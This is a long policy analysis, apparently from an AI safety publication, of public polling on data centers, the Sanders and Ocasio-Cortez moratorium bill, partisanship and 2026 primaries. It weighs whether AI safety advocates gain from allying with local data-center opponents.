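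Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults in January 2026 and published the results in March. It asked what effects people thought data centers had, which is a different matter from why they would oppose one. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* gives these answers:

| Effect on | Mostly bad | Mostly good |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39 percent | 4 percent |
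| Home energy costs | 38 percent | 6 percent |
| Quality of life nearby | 30 percent | 6 percent |
| Local jobs | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| Local tax revenue | 12 percent | 23 percent |

The survey's list did not include AI, so it can't show how much AI mattered. The survey does fit Masley's view that news coverage turned people against data centers. Pew Research Center's *Americans who have heard more about data centers are more negative* reports that 67 percent of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. But people who already disliked data centers may have read more about them.

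Opponents of data centers on Reddit also object most often to their use of water and power. For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected about 800 Reddit posts and 102,000 comments on data centers, ending in January 2026. They used a language model to sort the posts by stance and software to group the 243 opposing posts by argument. Resource use accounted for 42.8 percent of the opposing posts, disputes over siting and secrecy for 34.2 percent, political calls for a halt for 12.8 percent, and complaints about who profits and who pays for 8.2 percent. None of the groups concerned the dangers of AI models.

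However, the method made that result more likely. The researchers told the model to count a post as opposition if it expressed concern about resources, costs or health, but gave it no similar rule for concern about AI. The software also grouped the model's short explanations of its labels, and those explanations may have left out some of what people wrote. The opposing posts with the most votes and comments were about Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause rather than the most common arguments.

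### A target within reach

A safety advocate who wants to join the opponents argued instead in 2026 that people are angry about lost jobs, the power of technology companies, AI art and what chatbots do to children. They can't vote on any of those things, the advocate said, but they can fill a town meeting, so they use that power to fight data centers. Another participant in the discussion replied that most of the complaints really are local, and that opposition to AI and opposition to data centers come from somewhat different groups.

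Some reporters and organizers lean toward the first explanation. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) describes data centers as a stand-in for larger anxieties over AI, jobs and inequality. In the Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted, PauseAI Global chief executive Maxime Fournes said the buildings had given people a "very physical, concrete object of protest".

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a poll by the research firm Public First (not the election committee of the same name). It surveyed 2,007 adults in August 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers built. Supporters of building more data centers in America outnumbered opponents by 18 points when the stated purpose was online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but opponents led by 2 points when it was training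 AI models. Seb Wride, the firm's head of research, said the backlash reflected "growing concern about AI in general", according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026).

That is a large change for a few words in a question. Discussing a similar gap in another poll, Masley suggests that some respondents may know that AI data centers are often far larger than older ones. The poll also contains evidence for the local explanation. Forty-six percent opposed a new data center of any kind in their own community, while only 33 percent opposed building more AI-training centers somewhere in America. When the firm made respondents choose between considerations, they put resources and costs first (Public First 2026). AI evidently makes data centers less popular, but it doesn't seem to be most people's main objection.

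The answers also depend on whether the pollster mentions AI. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* gave people a list of five factors, including AI development, and close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five. In response to an open question, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". Town boards have to listen to complaints about water, so residents have a tactical reason to raise them at a hearing. That reason doesn't apply in a poll, though people may repeat arguments they have already used.

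A third explanation is distrust. Third Way's *What's in it for me* concludes that the opposition has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. Most participants in its research were open to new data centers if they believed their communities would get the promised benefits. Masley doubts that dislike of the companies is behind the backlash, since only 5 percent of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8 percent of Amazon. Amazon's warehouses are also popular, even though people who disliked the company could hurt it directly by blocking one. But people can like Amazon's deliveries and still distrust a developer's promises about their electricity bills.

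These explanations would lead to different alliances. People who object mainly to AI might stay involved for a campaign on frontier-model rules, while those who distrust the developer might support outside auditors because they already think companies shouldn't check their own work. That distrust is a more promising link to the safety advocates' demands than concern about water is. An organizer could test the link at a single meeting by asking who should inspect the cooling system and who should inspect the model.

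### People who hold both views

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports the best survey that asked the same people about both data centers and AI regulation. Of the 1,320 adults surveyed between June 16 and July 19, 2026, 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area and 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8 percent said it had done too much.

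The published results don't show how many people both oppose data centers (61 percent) and want more AI regulation (68 percent). The overlap must be at least 29 percent of respondents, because 61 and 68 add up to 129, and it can be at most 61 percent. So between just under half and all of the data-center opponents want more AI regulation. If the two opinions were unrelated, 68 percent of opponents would want it, the same as everyone else. An alliance would have a natural advantage only if the real share were well above that.

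Another Annenberg result suggests that worry about AI and opposition to data centers are only loosely connected. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 29 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of those who had never used it. But 60 percent of the heavy users opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64 percent of nonusers. A campaign against a data center is therefore likely to attract many people who use AI often and don't expect it to harm the country.

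VanderHart (2026) reports on a similar poll in Oregon, where DHM Research asked voters about AI, data centers and policies for both. Two-thirds supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers, and nearly three-quarters opposed tax breaks for them. Neither issue has much to do with how companies test their models.

"Too little" regulation is also a vague complaint. It could refer to a law on children's privacy, deepfakes or frontier models, and Annenberg's respondents were far gloomier about privacy and children's safety online than about most other subjects. Safety advocates would learn more by asking people whether outside testing of the most capable models should be required before release, and comparing the answers of those who do and don't oppose data centers.

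Since 68 percent already want more regulation, an alliance has limited room to add general support. It could be much more useful by finding the few percent who would call a legislator about model testing, but a question about "too little" regulation can't identify them.

### Extinction headlines and everyday worries

Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told Transformer that campaigners could discuss both AI's present harms and its less likely but very serious dangers without treating them as competing concerns. Many critics of AI disagree, saying that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs.

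The best experiments on this support Lurken. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

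The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 points in June. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in February they made people rate AI as more capable of causing those harms too, by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

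One contrary result came in May, when people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. The larger June experiment found no such drop.

These effects are small and were measured right after people read a few headlines once. A campaign repeats its message for months and competes for reporters, money and legislators' time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

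An alliance with data-center opponents raises the reverse question of whether messages about water and power bills change what people think about catastrophe. Safety advocates hope such messages would make people more receptive to warnings about frontier models, and fear they would crowd those warnings out. Hoes and Gilardi's finding doesn't answer this question, because a frightening headline may add a new worry when a headline about a familiar problem does not. Their data are public, however, and include people who read only about immediate harms, so anyone could check whether those people became more or less concerned about catastrophe. The result might not apply to data centers, since the harms they read about were problems like bias and misinformation, not local water shortages.

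Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply. They could randomly give residents a leaflet about a data center's water use, a leaflet about untested AI models, both or neither, and ask a few weeks later whether they supported outside testing. But even a useful effect might be small, and researchers would need about 3,700 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in support from 68 to 71 percent. Counting calls to a legislator's office would also be better than relying on opinions, because the alliance is supposed to produce calls.

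Annenberg's two surveys are a weaker test. Between the spring and the summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share who wanted more AI regulation stayed at 68 percent. That share should have risen if the campaigns had been persuading large numbers of people to support AI rules, or fallen if people had come to see data-center bans as a substitute. But each survey has a margin of error of about three or four points, so they could have missed a shift of that size.

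### Credit for banning buildings

Masley worries less about what voters believe than about what politicians can get credit for. He thinks voters would currently see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules to prevent AI catastrophes. He has seen more and more commentary that treats a moratorium as the hard line against the companies and rules on models as the friendlier option.

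Once a governor signs a moratorium on data centers, most voters will think the governor has done something about AI. A legislator who then proposes testing frontier models is asking for a second AI bill, and colleagues may not see why the state needs another. If the moratorium hardly slows training, safety advocates will have lost their best chance at a safety law and gotten little in return.

Masley says he doesn't know whether opposition to data centers will turn into support for AI safety rules, and that the public could get both data center limits and safety rules. The two kinds of bill often go to different committees, since land and power are separate subjects from software, so they may not compete for the same hearing. When a temporary halt expires, legislators also have to return to the subject.

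A data center moratorium could reduce demand for a law on AI models if voters credit it as action on AI in general. Voters who opposed a data center because of their electricity bills weren't asking for such a law, so a moratorium wouldn't reduce their demand for one. The drop would come from voters who are uneasy about AI in general and are satisfied when a politician does something visible. Gallup's figures suggest that such voters are a minority of the opponents, but safety advocates have the best chance of recruiting them.

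The 2027 legislative sessions will provide better evidence. Several new governors campaigned on a data center pause, and legislators in their states will also be able to vote on bills about AI models. If lawmakers who voted for a pause are more likely than their colleagues to support outside testing of models, Masley's fear will look exaggerated. If they start to cite the pause as a reason to wait, he will have been right.

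### "Useless" and "dangerous"

Masley divides AI's critics into those who think it is dangerous because it is very capable and those who think it is dangerous because it is stupid. He also worries that exaggerated figures on energy use push people toward the second view. In his experience, some groups reward members for refusing to consider that AI might be capable, and he thinks false claims about data centers help entrench that attitude.

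The two kinds of critic would write different laws. Several marchers at the joint London protest in February told Transformer that people mostly use AI for frivolous things such as memes. A musician named Andy suggested a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses. A safety advocate could support part of that, since a license implies that somebody checks the system first. But Andy's scheme would check whether an application is worthwhile, while a safety advocate would want to check whether the model can deceive its testers. Someone who thinks AI will never be capable of much has no reason to support that second check.

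Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that angry protest against "AI", as if it were one thing with a will of its own, supports the companies' story that they are building something immensely powerful. They describe posters at anti-AI protests that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics on chatbots' water use. They expect this kind of protest to make people overestimate AI, while Masley expects it to make people underestimate AI. Neither argument is based on measurements of how protesters' beliefs changed.

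A safety advocate might welcome the effect that Luccioni and LaCroix describe, since it would make warnings about powerful AI easier to believe. They also object that a law aimed at "AI" in general will fail because the word covers too many different technologies, and advocates should take this objection more seriously. Frontier-model rules largely avoid the problem by applying only to the most capable models, but a slogan at a joint rally with data center opponents won't include that distinction.

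Annenberg's figures are some evidence against Masley's worry that people who avoid AI won't take its dangers seriously. People who never use AI are the most likely to expect harm from it, even after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and several other differences. They may expect something like a flood of bad writing rather than the harms that concern safety advocates, and they may avoid AI because they already dislike it. But they are clearly not indifferent, and an advocate could start from their dislike and explain why more capable systems would be worse.

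### What people do after they win

Supporters of an alliance expect victories to build on one another. A resident who helps stop a data center learns that companies can lose, and she gains contacts and some practice at public speaking that she could use in the next campaign. By August 2026, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers, according to NationofChange, so there should be many such residents.

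Some of what opponents of data centers learn could be useful for AI policy. Kat Jones, the director of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, affectionately called her group's effort "a campaign of nerds" in the Guardian. Her supporters study cooling systems and the power grid and file freedom-of-information requests. They could readily ask a government what it knows about the models a data center will run. PauseAI UK, in *One year of PauseAI UK*, calls its February march with Pull the Plug a great success in coalition building and lists coverage in several national newspapers. But PauseAI UK is judging its own event, and newspaper coverage doesn't show that the march won new supporters for a pause.

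A campaign for AI safety rules also has to interest people who have already won locally. A group that has kept a data center out of its own town will readily help the next town, because the arguments and the opponent are the same. Campaigning for model testing would require the group to learn a new subject and lobby a different level of government. Members can also stop campaigning once they win, as happened after the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. A safety organization could gauge their interest by inviting the members of fifty successful local groups to a meeting on frontier models and counting who comes.

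### What brought people to PauseAI

News about AI models has drawn people to AI safety campaigning without a data center dispute. PauseAI's sign-ups rose after the Hugging Face hack, and several hundred people volunteered in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning, though its protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week probably helped. Pull the Plug, which campaigns on a much wider range of complaints, had about 300 members in total by October.

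Even in those weeks, people's worries were mixed. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told the Guardian that handing out leaflets in Brixton, in south London, had never been easier. Passersby mentioned declining thinking skills in schools and sloppy work at the office, and young people spoke more often about "killing everyone".

PauseAI grew fastest when alarming AI incidents were in the news, but polls show that most of the rise in opposition to data centers came before those incidents. Heatmap's figure had risen nearly all the way by May and gained only about four more points by August, after the first reports about Hugging Face. Annenberg finished its interviews on July 19, before most of the news. The incidents therefore don't explain most of the large rise in opposition.

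The two measures are hard to compare, because we can learn little about a whole country's opinions from a few hundred volunteers who fill in a form. If Annenberg repeated its questions, the results could show whether the incidents also changed the wider public's views. The data-center fights of the spring and summer left the share who want more regulation unchanged at 68 percent. A rise after the incidents would suggest that safety advocates gain more by explaining what the models have done than by joining campaigns against data centers.

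## The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill and the risk of partisanship

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would halt construction of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. Even if few voters connect opposition to data centers with rules on AI models, a single bill can combine them because legislators vote on the whole text. The bill is the closest thing so far to a test of the broad alliance, but its sponsors are two of the best-known politicians on the American left. Safety advocates had to decide whether supporting a bill that treats extinction as a serious risk was worth the danger of tying their cause to one party.

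### Eight conditions for ending the halt

The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) opens with a list of warnings about AI, most of them from people who run large companies. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe us out, Dario Amodei's doubt that society is mature enough for the power it is about to get, and Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon." It also gives the net worth of Musk and four other billionaires. Six of the list's ten entries concern lost jobs. A second list reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis said they would support slowing down if others did too, and cites the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A senator could not dismiss these warnings just by calling Hinton a pessimist, because the heads of AI companies have said similar things.

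The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law. Unlike most state moratoriums, it would also halt projects already under construction. The bill doesn't define "upgrading". If the word covers replacing old chips with new ones, companies couldn't get around the ban by installing newer chips in the data centers they already have.

A site counts as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill also leaves undefined. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. Asterisk objects that ordinary corporate and cloud data centers can have the same equipment.

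The halt would end only after Congress had passed laws that ensure all of the following, and had expressly lifted it:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and don't threaten workers' health, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Government policies prevent AI from displacing workers.
- The public gets a share of the AI companies' wealth.
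- New data centers don't raise anyone's electricity or utility bills.
- They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities they affect can approve or reject them.
- They receive no government subsidies.
- They create union jobs with strong labor standards.

Only the first condition is about what AI models might do. It is stronger than SB 53, which doesn't make developers wait for permission. But it requires review only before a product is released, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally to build the next one. The conditions also wouldn't bind a later Congress, which could address electricity bills and then lift the halt without requiring the review.

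The bill would have the Energy Department report every quarter on each AI data center's water, power, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and finances. The reports wouldn't have to include how many chips a site holds or whether it trains frontier models. Safety advocates would want to know both, and one added line in the bill could require this information.

The bill would ban exports of chips, servers and networking equipment meant for AI data centers in any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The United States would not have such laws on the first day, and hardly any other country would, so the ban would be nearly total at first. Read literally, it would also require foreign countries to match American conditions on subsidies and union labor. Nat Purser, a policy advocate who wrote the Asterisk article, thinks this wastes leverage that could support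 an international agreement on AI safety.

### "Plan B is Bernie"

Understanding AI reports that organizers at the San Francisco protest, a few days before the bill came out, said with some excitement that "we have Bernie on our side". Other safety advocates wished Sanders had proposed something else. One who opposed the moratorium thought he had described the danger of superintelligence well, but expected the public to hear an environmental message because most people already associated data centers with water and electricity. The advocate expected AI safety to become known for weak arguments about water as well as for left-wing politics.

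This advocate cited the 2024 election, when part of the technology industry reacted against progressives and moved toward Trump. People like David Sacks could point to the moratorium as proof that AI regulation was left-wing environmentalism presented as safety. Every later proposal to limit computing power would have to overcome that impression. The advocate would rather have spent the effort showing legislators how AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

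Several people replied in the bill's favor. One argued that if everyone stopped building data centers, the race to superintelligence would be much closer to ending, so Sanders was at least proposing the right kind of action. Another cared more about the message, because a ban would tell foreign governments and young researchers that the United States considered the technology dangerous, and a Congress that had passed one ban might add to it. A third used a forecasting model in which ending the growth of computing power in 2027 delayed AI that can automate coding from 2030 to 2039, although the delay was far shorter if growth ended in 2029. (The bill could not, of course, end that growth abroad.)

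One supporter was pleased with Sanders but sorry that he spent so much time attacking AI's ability to do people's work, which the supporter saw as the good part. The supporter wanted to disagree openly and early, before it became politically convenient to stay quiet. That seems a sensible habit for anyone joining a broad alliance.

Purser calls the conditions "a progressive policy grab bag" and thinks that tackling so many problems in one bill makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. She would prefer whistleblower protections and a federal AI safety institute with the power to evaluate frontier models. She argues that because the bill was never likely to pass, it will have only side effects. It might make AI safety a left-wing issue just when it needs support from both parties, or it might push Republicans to think harder about governing AI. She also notes that Sanders's statement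 began with the environment and electricity costs and came to AI safety last. The bill's findings, however, begin with catastrophe and never mention water.

A reader of her article defended the bill as coalition building and compared it to the movement for more housing, which includes developers, libertarians, young renters and some socialists, who may detest one another. People who came for the environment or for jobs might listen to a warning about AI if the bill also took their worries seriously. The comparison is good up to a point, but everyone in the housing movement wants more homes built. The moratorium's supporters agree on stopping but have eight different conditions for starting again.

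Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, treated the bill mostly as a warning. The White House had proposed light federal rules that would override state laws, and Carson thought the White House was taking a risk. "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment," he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. On this view, safety advocates could benefit from the bill without supporting it, because companies that fear a halt may accept a testing law. But the companies would have to believe a halt could happen, and in March one professional forecaster gave the bill a "less than zero" chance of passing.

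Sanders's talk of extinction also hurt him with some people on his own side. Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that it was "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

### A farmer's well and a county's consent

Some opponents of data centers also worried about the bill's politics. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, by a writer from a rural county in North Carolina, supports a moratorium but criticizes the sponsors for basing their case on redistribution, job losses and climate justice. People in the places where developers want to build talk about water, land, electricity and who gets to decide. A farmer whose well competes with a cooling system may have no opinion on taxing billionaires, but he thinks an outside company shouldn't be able to change his county irreversibly without its consent,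 and plenty of conservatives agree with him. A Republican legislator led a moratorium effort in Michigan, and the Missouri Farm Bureau has demanded that rural people have a say in whether farmland is built on.

The writer fears that if these people come to see the moratorium as a progressive project, they will leave and local coalitions will break up. One of the bill's conditions would let communities reject a data center, which is the principle the writer cares about. But a rural Republican would have to read past several other demands to find that condition, and would probably have heard about the bill from someone who opposed it.

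Safety advocates fear that the data-center fight will make AI safety partisan. The writer is worried instead about national politicians making the data-center fight itself partisan. A safety organization could also do that if it brought its own national cause and Democratic allies to a county meeting.

### Whether the parties are dividing

Voters are less divided by party than the bill's sponsorship suggests. Teirstein and Yoder report a Gallup poll in which 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed a local AI data center. Majority opposition in both parties is unusual for an American political dispute. A safety advocate who compared several polls from 2026 put the gap between the parties at 10 to 20 points, depending on the question. The polls used different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the gap is growing.

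Politicians of both parties have moved toward the buildout's opponents. In late 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium, and most Democrats asked about it at the time said no. By the following August, the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania wanted pauses in their states. The Democratic nominee for the same Michigan seat, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted no more approvals until there were "federal-level guardrails", according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). In November, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a moratorium and urged his party to act before it lost its majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that his colleague Roger Marshall had already said he would support local moratoriums because "people in Kansas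 are on fire".

President Trump makes the issue more partisan because his administration promotes data centers. Democrats can attack the buildout and the president together, while Republicans who oppose it have to contradict their party's leader. Trump hasn't defended the developers on everything, though. He said he would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican bill on who pays for data centers' electricity.

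Bipartisan support shrinks as the proposals get stronger. The House voted almost unanimously for an electricity-cost measure that requires state regulators to consider charging data centers for the power they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Regulators could consider the idea without acting on it. Most House Democrats voted against the permitting act in December. Ocasio-Cortez sponsors the House moratorium bill, H.R. 9442, and several other Democrats support it.

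### A question for the 2028 candidates

In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reports that one answered directly and none embraced the proposal. About half didn't reply, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Hardly anyone criticized Sanders either. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?"

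These politicians and their staff found it easier to discuss data centers than halting AI technology. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said that communities shouldn't get data centers they don't want, and the offices of two other senators said that developers should pay for their own energy. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on construction in three states. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her moratorium bill but declined to comment on halting AI technology.

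This last answer should bother supporters of a broad alliance. The House sponsor of a bill whose first condition concerns the future of humanity was willing to lead on data centers but, at least that week, unwilling to say whether companies should stop building uncontrollable machines. She may have been avoiding a fight with no legislation attached. Still, the advocate who opposed the bill had hoped it would make a pause on AI respectable without becoming law. By August it had helped make a pause on data center construction respectable, but ambitious Democrats still preferred not to discuss a pause on AI.

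Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, warned Axios that Vice President JD Vance might endorse a data-center moratorium before most Democrats did. An endorsement from a Republican nominee would probably do more to keep the issue bipartisan than anything safety advocates could arrange.

### The climate precedent

The fear of partisanship comes largely from climate policy. One safety advocate wrote in 2026 that polarization had slowed climate legislation to a crawl, and that with AI "we don't have time for that". In 2008 both major candidates for president supported a cap on carbon emissions. A bill to create one passed the House the next year with eight Republican votes but never passed the Senate. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy without a single Republican vote. Republicans repealed much of them in 2025, in the same tax and spending law from which the Senate had struck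 the ban on state AI rules.

So one party can pass a major law alone, but the next majority may undo it. The 2022 law also depended on a Democratic president and on budget rules that let the Senate approve taxes and spending by a simple majority. A law on testing frontier models would normally need 60 votes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). If all of them voted for the law, it would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and eleven to override a Trump veto. A treaty to pause frontier development would need two-thirds of the senators voting, whoever was president. Advocates who want a treaty therefore have more to lose from partisanship than those who want a state auditing law.

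AI differs from climate change in ways that may keep the parties from dividing as completely over it. Climate policy often required people to pay more for energy, while opponents of data centers say their opposition keeps bills down. Oil and coal companies had most of their political allies in one party, but the AI industry has donors to both parties and critics in both, and the building trades defend the buildout from inside the Democratic coalition. An incident like the Hugging Face hack happens on a particular day and involves an identifiable company, so politicians can respond to it without joining a long-running argument about science.

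But the two issues overlap. The advocate who raised the comparison suspects that the gap between the parties on data centers comes mostly from existing divisions over the environment. If so, campaigning on emissions would widen the gap, while campaigning on local control or rogue AI agents might not.

### Courting conservatives

The same advocate concluded that safety advocates should probably stop campaigning on the left and work on Republican politicians. Another advocate had earlier made an argument about allying with national conservatives, who put nation, faith and family ahead of free markets. This advocate listed national conservatives' objections to AI, including mass unemployment, sexual chatbots, harm to family life, and rule by unaccountable Silicon Valley executives, and thought they offered more common ground than the AI ethics camp did.

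A skeptic replied that acting on most of these complaints would restrict how people use AI but not how it is developed. Some nationalists want the United States to leave the United Nations, so they seem unlikely to support joint limits with China on computing power. The skeptic would work with them on single issues, such as defeating federal preemption. Some others said that an ally who wants to stop superintelligence needn't agree about anything else. Others doubted that conservatives loyal to Trump would keep their position if he told them to drop it.

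Hawley's record partly answers the skeptic. He opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack and asked at a Senate hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue", which is close to what safety advocates want senators to ask. But the doubt about loyalty is harder to dismiss while Trump is president. A safety organization will need Republican votes for any federal law in the next two years. It can seek them without losing Democratic votes if it hasn't signed a letter that insults either party.

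### Foushee, Wiener and Bores

Safety advocates and the left opposed each other in several Democratic primaries in 2026. In North Carolina's fourth district, Representative Valerie Foushee faced Nida Allam, a county commissioner whom Sanders supported. Allam wanted a national moratorium on data centers, while Foushee wanted local leaders to decide, according to Michigan Public's *North Carolina Democrats latest to chart future of the party* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC, which is part of Carson's Public First network and backed by Anthropic, spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee. NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left* reports that she won by about 1,200 votes on March 3. Carson made his remark about plan B three weeks after his network helped defeat Allam.

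If about 600 of Foushee's voters had chosen Allam, people would have drawn the opposite lesson from the race. AI was also not the only factor. Foushee had the governor's endorsement, progressive groups spent nearly $2 million for Allam, and Allam's last advertisement was about the war with Iran. Hundreds of residents fighting a data center near Apex had asked the candidates to refuse money from AI super PACs, according to The American Prospect (2026). Foushee opposed that data center as well, so voters who cared only about that issue could have picked either candidate.

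In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, ran for Nancy Pelosi's House seat against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Chakrabarti lost in the June primary, and in November Wiener beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor backed by labor and Pelosi. KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported him leading 55 to 44 percent with 57 percent of the vote counted. Chan conceded but expected the margin to narrow. Congress will gain a member who has written frontier-model rules, but San Franciscans may well have elected him for his housing laws. Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) describes a long record on subjects from housing to transgender rights, and his victory statement mentioned AI only in passing.

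The most expensive of these contests was the June 23 primary in Manhattan, which Alex Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 39 to 35 percent. Bores was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law for frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and super PACs on the safety side spent more than $19 million for him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and Governor Hochul, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A prediction market put Bores's chance of winning at 10 percent when the industry began attacking him and at 31 percent the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him.

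Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a national halt to data-center construction, so the result doesn't show whether Democrats prefer AI safety or a moratorium. Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections in which AI groups had spent money and found that the companies were getting very little for it. Endorsements, wars and famous names all affect the vote, so a single race is weak evidence, and three races chosen because they were interesting are not much stronger.

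The primaries are better evidence about the organizations than about the voters. Public First was willing to spend heavily against a supporter of the moratorium in a district where residents were fighting a data center. If a safety organization proposes an alliance, the Sanders camp has reason to ask which candidates its donors will support next time.

### The bill after November

Sanders renewed his demand for a national moratorium as soon as the November results came in. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports that in an NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed new data centers in their communities, and 56 percent called the issue a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. On November 17, House Democrats and members-elect urged passage of the bill at a press conference hosted by Food & Water Watch outside the Capitol. Jim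 McGovern, an original cosponsor, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the House floor, and would normally become its chair in January. He said "the alarm bells are flashing", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the grid, and dirty air and water.

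Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona went further than any of the presidential hopefuls had in August. She wants Democrats to begin by pausing the development of advanced AI, regulating the industry and banning superintelligence, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. Safety advocates who doubt the moratorium could support her proposal without defending claims about data centers' water use.

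The moratorium bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. The sponsors can reintroduce it in a friendlier House, but it would still need votes from Republican senators and the signature of a president who wants more data centers, so it is very unlikely to become law before 2029.

Narrower bills have better prospects. At least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed bans on data centers on public lands, and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who will lead the Senate's energy committee, is also working on legislation on the issue. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, has suggested bills that would make large data centers pay for their electricity and disclose their water use. These proposals address the local conditions in the Sanders bill but omit its first condition, the review of AI models. Safety advocates who want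 to keep that condition have until the new Congress meets to ask the sponsors for a separate bill on it, preferably one that also covers models a company keeps for its own use.

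## How allies' conduct and funding affect credibility

Before reading a safety organization's draft of a testing law, a legislator may look up the organization's allies and donors. She may hold it against the organization if an ally has smashed a window, or doubt that the people calling her office speak for many other voters if a billionaire has paid for the campaign. Advocates who want to avoid alliances with local and labor groups expect both reactions. The evidence partly supports them, but it also suggests that safety organizations would face some attacks no matter whom they worked with.

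### When radicals help moderates

In the radical flank effect, a movement's more extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Moderates may look reasonable next to the radicals, or the public may blame them for what the radicals do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, people read different versions of a description of an animal rights group. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals for food. It either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of another group, which demonstrated peacefully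 against cruelty to farm animals, and rated it. The second experiment was similar but used climate groups.

People who had just read about the radical tactics gave the peaceful group more support. The gain was small in both experiments, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings varied). A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't produce this gain. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the peaceful group gained. Six earlier experiments, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, similarly found that extreme protest made people identify less with several kinds of political movements.

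Later tests on environmental protest have had mixed results. After Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the motorway around London in November 2022, people who had become more aware of the group identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran experiments on a British campaign about university catering and an American one against fracking. The presence of radicals raised support for the moderates in the catering campaign, but only lowered support for the radicals in the fracking campaign.

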